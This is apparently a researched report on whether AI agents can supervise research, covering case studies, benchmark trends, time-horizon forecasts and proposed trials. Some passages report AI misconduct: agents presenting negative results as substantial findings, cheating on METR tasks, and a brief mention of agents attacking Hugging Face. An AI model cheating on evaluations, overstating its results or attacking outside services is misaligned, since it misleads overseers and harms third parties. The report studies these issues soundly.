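*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026) reports a test in which agents ran whole research projects. Two teams had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made them public. For each paper, an agent got the team's research question, six days, $3,000 to spend on models, additional credit for experiments and full access to the web. The team then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

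The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering without help. But the authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They described unprincipled choices of data and experiments, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and writing so dense that it was hard to tell what mattered.

The agents understood the questions and proposed directions that closely resembled the human authors' own. They then tested those ideas on small, handmade or artificial datasets, got negative results and presented them as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

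Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to get reviews from other AI systems, and these reviews identified many of the faults that the human authors later found. No review recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of this self-review. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings instead of running the better experiments they needed.

Agents had much the same fault in this experiment as in Station, where the supervisor has to stop them from changing direction too soon. They abandon a hard question early and then stay with an easier one for too long. A rule against changing direction fixes only the first problem and may make the second worse.

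Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on the same question, so they may have preferred their own approach. Conference reviewing is inconsistent too. When NeurIPS ran its review process twice, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected the second time. That inconsistency probably matters less here, because these two papers were far from the borderline.

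Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, and almost every fault reappeared. Gusev and Bernal Neira had a higher opinion of the drafts they got from the same model, but they were working on theory and judged the drafts themselves. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have since overtaken both models in the test, so the rejections are better evidence of what models could do in the spring and summer of 2026 than of what they could do in December.

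### Eighty-six papers that beat the human result

Nam, Yoon and colleagues at Google Cloud report almost the opposite result in *ScientistTwo* (2026). They gave their system 107 problems from papers accepted at leading conferences, along with each paper's code. The system improved on the best human result on 86 of the problems, by an average of 25.2%, and wrote papers about its methods. Two AI reviewers gave these papers average ratings of 7.5 and 5.7 out of 10, higher than they gave papers accepted at two leading conferences, NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR 2026.

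The two projects differ in almost every respect:

| | Two case studies | ScientistTwo |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A research question | A specified problem and working code |
| Feedback during the work | Reviews by other AI systems | A program that scores each solution |
| Who graded the papers | Authors of the original studies | Two AI reviewers |
| Number of projects | 2, plus one repeat | 107 |

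The other evidence suggests that agents succeed with an executable metric and fail without one, but this contrast can't prove it, because the graders, the models and the starting points changed as well.

The choice of graders matters a lot. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) cautions against relying on one of the two, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, alone. According to *ScientistOne* (2026), the other, ScholarPeer, runs on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a Google model helped grade a Google system's papers. But ScholarPeer is not especially generous, since it accepted only 6 of 15 papers by ScientistOne.

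In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts by every measure they could construct. But a reviewer can write useful criticism and still give the wrong overall score. This possibility would also fit the case studies, where AI reviewers spotted many of the real faults.

Lenient AI graders are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because AI reviewers kept rejecting the case-study papers too. The starting point may explain more. Nam and colleagues took their problems from accepted papers, so experts had already judged each one worth a paper. They also gave their system a number to improve, and beating the best known result is a recognized way to get a machine learning paper accepted. Kirgis's agents had to decide what would count as an answer, and they went wrong at that step.

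ScientistTwo's results are still valuable. Nam and colleagues reran the code to confirm the reported scores and found no invented references among 1,814. A professor with a method, a test and a hundred variations to try could give that work to such a system today. Many student projects in machine learning involve very similar work.

### What people still supplied

Each of these experiments left part of the supervisor's job to people or to a program:

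| Experiment | Who chose the problem | How the agents judged progress | Who divided the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phased teams | People | Agents checked each promising answer | People designed the phases |
| Maestro | People | Lean checked the proofs, and a model decided how to respond to failures | A model |
| Station | People set the question, and agents chose directions within it | Agents reviewed their own work, and a supervisor discouraged early changes | Each agent planned its own work |
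| 936 agents | People set the topics, and agents chose the questions | Agents reviewed papers and ran each other's code | The agents |
| Case studies | People | The agent decided, with advice from AI reviewers | The agent |
| ScientistTwo | People, through their published papers | A program scored the solutions | The system |

Models can clearly divide a problem, although they may also divide one that should have stayed whole. They can judge progress well when they have a proof checker or a score to measure it. Without either, they often recognize faults but respond wrongly. The agents in the case studies could do the experiments but could not tell that they were the wrong ones. This evidence counts against the assumption that supervision is no harder for a model to learn than research, at least for the models of mid-2026.

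Choosing a problem is the hardest of the three abilities to assess, because people set the field, topic or question every time. The agents' choices within those limits ranged from directions that matched the experts' own to proposals an expert rated 1 out of 5.

The Station rater didn't compare the agents' proposals with proposals from students and professors, so we can't tell how unusual the low ratings are. Students would probably have been rated low too, which is one reason professors choose projects for beginners. An agent that proposes dull questions may therefore still do a student's work well, but to lead the group it would have to choose questions about as well as the professor does.

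## Dated forecasts and how they have fared

Few people who compare agents with students or professors give dates. OpenAI, Schwartz and some small groups of forecasters do, and one of their dates has already passed. None of them specifically forecast when an AI could run a research group, so the reader has to infer which of the two arrangements each forecast is about.

### OpenAI's intern and its researcher

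The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in an October 2025 livestream that he expected AI systems to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced AI research by March 2028.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first target, a research intern, "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

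Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. OpenAI also did not say how often its system had to succeed, so an agent that finishes a three-day task once in ten attempts would count as able to carry out such tasks. The claim is still easy to believe, because the definition requires little. Claude arguably met it in December 2025, when it did a calculation under Schwartz's direction that would have taken him months.

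OpenAI's announcement did not define the second target, an automated researcher. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and work with less supervision, which is most of what the head of an AI-led group does. OpenAI says only that it wants a researcher that can work "under human supervision". An agent that completed month-long projects without choosing any of them might therefore meet OpenAI's description but not Kahn's.

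Meeting the first target is weak evidence that the second will be met if the second includes choosing research questions. In September OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In November it said that "humans are still central to AI development", according to Udinmwen (*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

OpenAI could also deliberately miss its March 2028 deadline for an automated researcher. Kahn describes an essay in which Pachocki expects progress to depend increasingly on how well companies can monitor their models, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks that summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI misses the deadline, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it was being cautious or was unable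 to build the system.

### Schwartz's years of graduate school

Schwartz has three dates on his scale: coursework level in August 2025, second-year level in December 2025, and the level of a new PhD or postdoc in March 2027. The first two are observations, and he got the third by what he calls "blunt extrapolation".

If models advance by a year of graduate school every four months, they would reach the third year in April 2026, the fourth in August, the fifth in December, and a first postdoc in April 2027, within a month of the date he forecast.

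A straight line fits any two points, so the fit is not evidence that progress is steady. The result also depends heavily on the two dates. If each date could be off by a month, models would take between two and six months to advance by one year of graduate school, and would complete the four remaining steps between July 2026 and January 2028.

What the scale measures also changes, from courses to one closely supervised calculation and then, from the third year on, to the ability to choose a direction. Schwartz says that models lack taste and that he isn't sure how they will get to the next level. His dates support the claim that models were improving quickly at defined work in one field, but they can't support a prediction of the month when models will acquire taste.

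With about three months left, the forecast already looks too cautious in one respect. In May 2026, Haggstrom judged GPT-5.5 Pro's mathematics to be close to a passable dissertation, and models have since proved far harder results. But when Schwartz took Claude's work to specialists in other fields, they usually found it sound but not very interesting. Whether models have reached PhD level depends on whether a PhD certifies technical skill or the ability to find a good problem. Technical skill alone would help a human-led group, but an AI-led group also needs the ability to find good problems.

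### Forecasts of a researcher that replaces people

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, a preliminary analysis with more data had raised this estimate to about 75%.

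The group's latest forecast is the most direct one about AI-led research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Roughly, this is the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. A company with only automated researchers would need them to choose problems as well as solve them. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

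They changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. By these estimates, AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence for this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

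Even if the estimate is right, a speed-up is far short of autonomy. By Amdahl's law, people could still be doing 59% of the work as slowly as before, including choosing every problem. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues requires the human share to fall to zero within about a year, and the speed-up so far doesn't show that the remaining work will be as easy to automate as the work already automated.

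Others expect it to take longer. In February 2026 METR published a simple model by its researcher Thomas Kwa, which predicts that 99% of AI research and development will be automated in about 2032. Kwa made this forecast before most of the progress in AI in 2026, so he might now choose an earlier date.

| Forecast | Due | Group it concerns | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research intern (OpenAI, October 2025) | September 2026 | Human-led | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
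| PhD or postdoc level (Schwartz, early 2026) | March 2027 | Human-led for technical skill, AI-led for taste | Arguably met for skill, not for taste |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (Lifland and colleagues, November 2026) | 2027 | AI-led | Open |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI, October 2025) | March 2028 | AI-led, if it sets its own questions | Open |
| 99% of AI research and development automated (Kwa of METR, February 2026) | About 2032 | AI-led | Open |

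All of these forecasts except Schwartz's are about AI research, in which experiments run on computers and a program can often score the result. A biology group that grows cells would probably have to wait longer.

Recent forecasts have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, as did Todd. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, though someone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

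If the same stretch applied to the 29 months between October 2025 and March 2028, OpenAI's automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and early 2033. This applies a rule about short forecasts very loosely, but it gives a rough idea of how much delay to allow for.

### Turning a time horizon into a date

Extrapolating time horizons is one way to get a date without relying on anyone's intuition. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each agent's chance of success to how long the tasks took people. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. For OpenAI's o3 it was about 110 minutes, and the best horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

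If the doubling continues, the wait for a longer horizon is

months = doubling time × log2(target length / present horizon)

If the horizon is 16 hours now and doubles every four months, it would reach 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work, in about 13 months. That tenfold increase takes log2(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings.

The newest published figures are better than that. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models now have a time horizon of about a working week, and it doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would double twice, from 40 hours to 160, in about seven months.

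But an agent that fails half the time is frustrating to supervise. METR also calculates a horizon at 80% success, which is much shorter. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5. If the ratio is the same for today's models, their 80% horizon is a little over seven hours.

Estimates based on real work are much lower again. Faisal reports a calculation by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. At 80% success, Naam estimated a horizon for everyday tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The estimates from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, or roughly 5 and 11 hours, so the seven-hour figure is at least in the right range.

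The table shows how long it would take, counting from late November 2026, to reach a 160-hour horizon. The slower doubling time is 196.5 days. When METR (2026) last revised its older set of tasks, it found this doubling time over the whole period since 2019.

| Success rate and type of task | Horizon now | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, METR's tasks | 40 hours | 7 months (mid-2027) | 13 months (end of 2027) |
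| 80%, METR's tasks | About 7 hours | 16 months (early 2028) | 29 months (spring 2029) |
| 80%, everyday work at OpenAI | 16 minutes | 33 months (summer 2029) | 60 months (late 2031) |
| 80%, everyday work at Google | 9 minutes | 36 months (late 2029) | 65 months (spring 2032) |

The answer ranges from seven months to more than five years. The doubling time, which gets most of the attention, changes it by a factor of less than two, while the definition of success and the type of work change it by a factor of five. The estimates in the last two rows also depend on horizons for everyday work doubling at the same rate as horizons on METR's tasks, which nobody has established.

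Other evidence suggests that agents do worse on everyday work than on tests. According to Faisal, OpenAI says its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### How solid the horizons are

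The doubling time is the most reliable part of the calculation. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift a forecast date by more than four months at the current pace.

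Long tasks are the main difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The November update added longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimates.

How cheating is scored can change the estimate even more. In June METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of them robust. The gap between the lowest and highest equals more than 16 months of progress at the current pace. A professor would presumably count cheating as failure and use the lowest figure.

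The same multiple can also mean different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same is true of everyday work, the horizons of 9 and 16 minutes could soon rise quickly, and the last two rows of the table would be too pessimistic.

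Such forecasts are hard to get right, even for well-informed forecasters. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra then raised the guess to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November figure of about 40 hours is well above the first guess and well below the second, though METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

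### Why a long task is not a supervised group

METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because separate people could do them all at once. A research group's year contains a lot of separate work like this, so a group could produce years of research with agents whose time horizon is a few days. A 160-hour horizon therefore can't simply be read as the ability to run a month-long project, or a horizon of several years as the ability to run a group.

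Cotra takes this idea further, suggesting that agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. A one-hour task, such as fixing a single bug, is almost impossible to divide, but a month's work is fairly easy to divide, and people nearly always divide projects that take years. Manager AIs would spend their week dividing up the work, other AIs would do the pieces, and good records would mean that no one had to remember the whole project.

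Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the bigger picture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that understanding might take two months.

If so, the date for an AI-led group depends on the supervisor's task. Two months is about 320 hours of work, which is three doublings from 40 hours, or about 11 months at the current pace. But that figure applies only if AI systems improve at planning projects as fast as they improve at programming. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear goals and automatic scoring, which research plans lack.

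A group's success also depends on how its members' failures combine. If a project needs all ten of its parts, agents that succeed 80% of the time will complete all ten on the first attempt in 11% of projects. A supervisor who notices each failure and repeats that part needs an average of 12.5 attempts to finish all ten. If the supervisor can't detect failures, most projects will contain at least one failed part. The horizon measures how often agents fail but doesn't measure whether a supervisor notices.

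It is hard to say what time horizon corresponds to a programmer's job, and even harder for a professor's. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had to choose the horizon at which an AI would be so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In April, Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because he was impressed by Opus 4.6. At his doubling time of four months, this alone brought the date forward by about six months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted that any finite horizon corresponds to the milestone, and preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

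METR's November update included a few tasks that are closer to a professor's work. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the designs useful for their own research, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Faisal reports that a year earlier METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and that Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar". Like Schwartz's two levels, two ratings on one kind of task are too little evidence to forecast a date.

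### Whether measured limits expire

Gusev and Bernal Neira think people make too much of results like these, which are evidence only about one model on one date. To show how quickly limits expire, they look for tests that researchers have repeated on newer models:

| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks (reproducing published results) | 21% (2024) | 78% (model from late 2025) |
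| MLE-bench (machine learning competitions) | 17% (October 2024) | 64% (February 2026) |
| Terminal-Bench Science (research workflows) | 10% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 65% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The people who maintain CORE-Bench have declared it solved. On Terminal-Bench Science, Claude Fable 5.1 also reached 53%.

A limit can also disappear without a new model. In the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, experts rejected both of Opus 4.8's papers. ScientistTwo uses the same model for its coding and experiments, and Gusev and Bernal Neira report that nine human reviewers judged 33 of its papers to be on a par with accepted ones. A failure may therefore be due to the harness as much as to the model, although the tasks also differed.

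This is a good argument against calling anything permanently out of reach, but a much weaker one that agents will soon supervise research. A program can score the results on all three tests, so they show that models quickly overcome limits on tasks that can be scored this way. There is no long series of repeated tests of how well models choose problems. The sample may also overstate progress, since Gusev and Bernal Neira found no later results for several older tests, and researchers may be keener to rerun a test when they expect a better score.

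The trend could also stop. Models learn from human writing, and one projection has companies using up the public stock between 2026 and 2032. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power for training and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, which would slow progress unless automated research makes up for it. Governments or companies could decide to slow AI development. Gusev and Bernal Neira accept that a plateau is possible, but point out that people were already predicting one in 2022 and that models have so far passed every predicted plateau.

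A plateau in AI ability would damage the forecast of AI-led research groups far more than the forecast of human-led ones. Human-led groups could keep spreading with today's models, because many researchers have hardly started using them and the price of a given level of ability falls every year. Gusev and Bernal Neira say their claim that agents can automate much of ordinary theoretical research would survive, since it rests on work that agents have already done. A plateau would contradict their expectation that agents will move far ahead of people. The forecasts of AI-led groups for 2027 and 2028 would also fail, unless today's models have better judgement than anyone has yet measured.

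## Measurements and trials that would test the claim

A forecast can be tested only if it is worded so that it could turn out false. The two statements below and the trials that follow are this report's own proposals, and none of the forecasters has agreed to them.

| | Human-led group | AI-led group |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Computational physics and astronomy | The same |
| Share of groups | At least 25% of university groups | At least 5% of university groups |
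| Number of agents | One person directs at least ten at once, each on a separate project | A model directs at least ten at once, each on a separate project |
| Project length | At least 40 hours of a beginner's time | The same |
| Human supervision | At most two hours per project, including choosing it and checking the result | At most one hour a week for the whole group, which leaves the choice of projects to the model |
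| Quality | Blind experts find at least half of a random sample acceptable | The same, and they rate the choice of problems as highly as that of human group leaders |
| Date | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |

A result is "acceptable" if it is correct and answers the question, and the expert would use it in a paper without redoing the work. Two hours for a 40-hour project is about what the Michigan State mentors gave their students. The statements count separate projects because an agent can start ten subagents on a single project, leaving the supervisor only one project to follow.

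All of these numbers are debatable. Someone who thinks 25% is too demanding can choose 10% instead, as long as they do so before the results come in. The share of groups that work this way also depends on money and habit, so a statement could prove false even if the agents were good enough. Testing the claim therefore requires both trials of what agents and supervisors can do and a survey of how many groups work this way.

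### What the available measures show

Companies already publish many numbers about their agents, but most of them could rise a long way without making either statement true.

| What it measures | Examples | How it can rise while the forecasts stay false |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Agent hours, tokens, lines of code, number of papers | Agents spend longer on hopeless approaches, or people post drafts they have not read |
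| Delegation | Tasks finished without help, interventions per project | People hand over easier tasks, or stop looking for mistakes |
| Research value | Blind expert ratings, replications, later use by others | The writing improves but the ideas don't, agents replicate trivial results, or agents cite each other |

Activity is the easiest thing to measure. The Rundown AI reports that agents' running time per researcher at OpenAI has increased elevenfold. OpenAI's November report lists lines of code and experiments as "outputs", although a group can write a lot of code and run many experiments without learning anything. In September, OpenAI said that the amount of code is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how closely it tracks research progress.

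Paper counts can understate or overstate how much AI has added to research. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) found only weak evidence of a big acceleration in the number of papers on the preprint server arXiv. AI may still have added more than that count shows, since groups may have put the extra work into longer or better papers. A count can also include papers that are wrong. OpenAI withdrew three of its mathematical manuscripts the day after releasing them, because of a sign error, and revised 14 others the same day.

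Measures of delegation are closer to what the forecasts predict. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they allocate computing power. According to The Rundown AI, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task here means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, so a person could still be choosing every problem. The figure also relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

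Counting interventions has a worse flaw, because a supervisor who stops reading never intervenes. Suppose two projects each contain four serious errors, and one supervisor catches all four while the other catches none. Judged by the count, the careless supervisor's agents appear to need no help. A count of interventions is useful only alongside an independent check of the results.

Expert ratings and acceptances come closer to measuring research value, but only if researchers report every attempt. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, generating a paper is so cheap that a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. If each paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 60 has about a 95% chance of getting at least one accepted. Novelty needs a separate check, but Ding and colleagues found a reported method for checking it in only 38% of the systems they examined.

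It takes a long time to measure whether others later use a result, but this is hard to fake if using the result takes time or resources. For example, in OpenAI's November interviews, researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. A careful record of where each idea came from would be better evidence of research taste than any number of agent hours. The only evidence so far of where these ideas came from is what people at the company recall, and some of them also complained about the agents' research judgement.

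Even a reliable estimate of how fast a whole company is progressing wouldn't show whether people or models were doing the supervising. METR's estimate for Anthropic also varies, from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

### A trial that changes only the supervisor

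To find out what a supervisor contributes, one can give the same projects to the same agents and change only who supervises them:

1. Working researchers supply 90 student-sized projects whose answers are not public. They provide the question, the data and any code, but no hints about which approach will work.
2. Each project runs four times, with the same worker agents, the same number of days and the same total budget for computing.
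3. The supervisor is an expert in the field, a novice with a science degree in another field, a model, or nobody.
4. Supervisors communicate with the agents only by text and may not edit files or do the calculations themselves. The human supervisors have two hours per project.
5. The agents write up their results in a standard format, and a separate model edits every report for readability.
6. Three experts judge whether each result is acceptable, without knowing who supervised it.

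The supervising model's computing comes out of the total budget, so supervision has to improve the work more than giving that computing to the agents would. The trial should also record how long the agents wait for answers, because Gusev and Bernal Neira think waiting was a large part of the harm they did.

The runs without a supervisor need an automatic message that tells the agents to continue until their time or budget runs out. Otherwise, a supervisor could appear effective just by telling agents that stopped early to keep going. One of Kirgis's agents declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. On another test, the people running GPT-5.5 had to prompt it to continue every time it stopped early.

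The readability edit applied to every project keeps the judges from recognizing unsupervised work by its prose. Kirgis and colleagues had to ask their agents for a rewrite because the first versions were inscrutable, and most human supervisors would do the same. The judges can also guess who supervised each project, and if they are right much more than a quarter of the time, the blinding has failed.

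| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Expert and nobody | Whether supervision improves the work or mostly gets in the way |
| Expert and novice | Whether the supervisor has to know the field |
| Model and expert | Whether a model can do the supervisor's job once a person has chosen the problem |
| Model and nobody | Whether a supervising model adds anything that the agents don't already do for themselves |

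The human-led statement requires at least half of the experts' projects to be acceptable after no more than two hours of supervision each. They don't have to beat the other projects. If the unsupervised projects do equally well, the agents are good enough for a human-led group, but the human may as well only choose the problems and collect the results.

### How many projects the trial needs

Suppose 30% of projects are acceptable with one kind of supervisor and 50% with another. At the usual 5% significance level, the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The number of projects needed for each kind of supervisor is about

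*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and 7.85 comes from the choice of 5% and 80%. Here *n* = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.04 ≈ 90, so four kinds of supervisor need 360 project runs in all.

| Acceptable projects | Runs needed for each kind of supervisor |
|---|---|
| 30% and 40% | About 350 |
| 30% and 50% | About 90 |
| 30% and 60% | About 40 |
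| 30% and 70% | About 20 |

The trial would need more runs if its judges were unreliable. The two NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, as would be expected if each were independently wrong about 15% of the time. If a single judge with that error rate assessed each run, a true difference of 20 points would look like 14, and the trial would need about 190 runs per kind of supervisor. A majority vote of three such judges would reduce this to about 120.

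Testing every supervisor on the same problems makes the comparison more precise, because problems differ so much in difficulty. Du and Chung's agents recovered 75.8% of the findings on one task and 41.9% on another, a larger gap than the one between agents with and without a supervisor and self-review. If results on the same problem have a correlation of 0.3, 63 shared problems give as much information as 90 unmatched ones. Ninety is therefore a reasonable number to plan for, although 120 would be safer.

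The trial also needs plenty of human supervisors. If nine experts each supervised ten projects, a few unusually good or bad experts could distort the result. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between the results of projects under the same expert, the 90 runs would provide only as much information as 47 independent ones. Having thirty experts supervise three projects each would lose much less information.

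Showing that a model supervises as well as an expert is harder than showing that it is worse. If both reached exactly 50% on 90 unmatched projects each, the 95% confidence interval would still run from the model being 15 points worse to it being 15 points better. A trial would need about 390 projects each to have a good chance of ruling out a ten-point disadvantage for the model. A small trial that found "no significant difference" would therefore be weak evidence that AI-led groups do as well as expert-led ones.

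### Existing studies and cheaper versions

No published trial seems to compare all four kinds of supervisor. Du and Chung come closest, but they ran each version only three times, removed the self-review along with the supervisor, and used no human supervisors.

*Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026) compares human-led with autonomous research on retrieving telecom tickets, but acknowledges that the comparison was not controlled. The autonomous agents started from documentation, data, code and baselines that people had designed, so some of the human researchers' work counted towards the agents' results. The paper suggests larger, controlled sets of research campaigns as future work. Long's AI-Supervisor would be an obvious candidate to supervise such campaigns, because Long has so far evaluated it only through case studies.

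Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 per project for model use. At that rate, 360 runs would cost about $1.1 million, plus the hardware for experiments. That is a lot for a university, but an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of agent use would spend $1.1 million in 47 days at the October rate that EconoTimes reports.

The judging would be harder to arrange. If three experts each spent a day on every result, they would need 1,080 working days in total, or about five years of one person's time. The human supervisors would need only 360 hours.

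A cheaper version could use shadow evaluation, Kirgis and colleagues' method in which a team grades agents' work on the team's own unpublished question. The agents would also get the data and code as they were when the team began. The team's paper provides a standard of quality, and the team's records show roughly how many hours the project took.

As in the case studies, the graders would know that an AI had written the papers. This would matter much less in a comparison of supervisors, because agents would have written all the papers and the graders wouldn't know which supervisor had overseen each one. A general dislike of AI papers would lower every score without favouring any supervisor.

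Twenty unpublished projects would be enough to detect a difference between 30% and 70%, but not one between 30% and 50%. Dropping the novices would save another quarter of the cost. Published studies are far easier to find, and Kirgis and colleagues cite a natural-science project by Ahmed and colleagues that used published studies and graders who hadn't written them. But the answers to published studies may already be in the agents' training data, or the agents may find them online.

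Letting AI reviewers do the grading could save money, but they would first have to be tested on agents' papers that experts had accepted. In the case studies, the AI reviewers rejected both papers, as the human graders did. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewers recognized poor work or rejected everything.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with newer models, and they invite people who disagree with them to collaborate. If they added a choice of supervisors, the new experiment would include most of this trial.

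Researchers should run all the projects in the trial within about a month. Time horizons double more than three times a year at the pace METR currently measures, so a year-long trial would describe agents that nobody used any more. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. Keeping a third of the projects secret would let researchers repeat the trial on the next models.

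### Letting the supervisor choose the problem

In the trial so far, people choose every problem, so it can't test the strongest form of an AI-led group, in which the AI chooses them. Researchers could test that ability separately by asking heads of research groups, students and a model to propose 90 projects each from the same one-sentence description of a field. Experts would rate the proposals without knowing who wrote them.

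This test would take the least work of any in this section. An expert could rate all 270 proposals in 45 hours, at ten minutes each. It would also supply the comparison with human proposals that Du and Chung's study lacks.

Experts may misjudge proposals, particularly unusual ones, so the next step is to carry out a random sample of them with the same agents and supervisor. Judges would rate the results blind, and two years later someone would count the results that people outside the project had used. A model that matched the heads of groups on the first ratings but not on later use would probably have learned what a good proposal sounds like.

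### Adding projects until quality falls

Another trial would test how many agents one person can direct. Twenty experts would each supervise batches of five, ten and twenty simultaneous projects, in random order, with 20 hours for each batch. They would approve the results they considered acceptable. Blind judges would then grade five randomly chosen projects from each batch, for a total of 100 per batch size.

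Counting good results isn't enough to find the limit, as these invented figures show:

| Projects at once | Hours for each | Acceptable results | Unacceptable results the expert signs off | Share of signed-off results that are unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.2 | 6% |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 17% |
| 20 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 54% |

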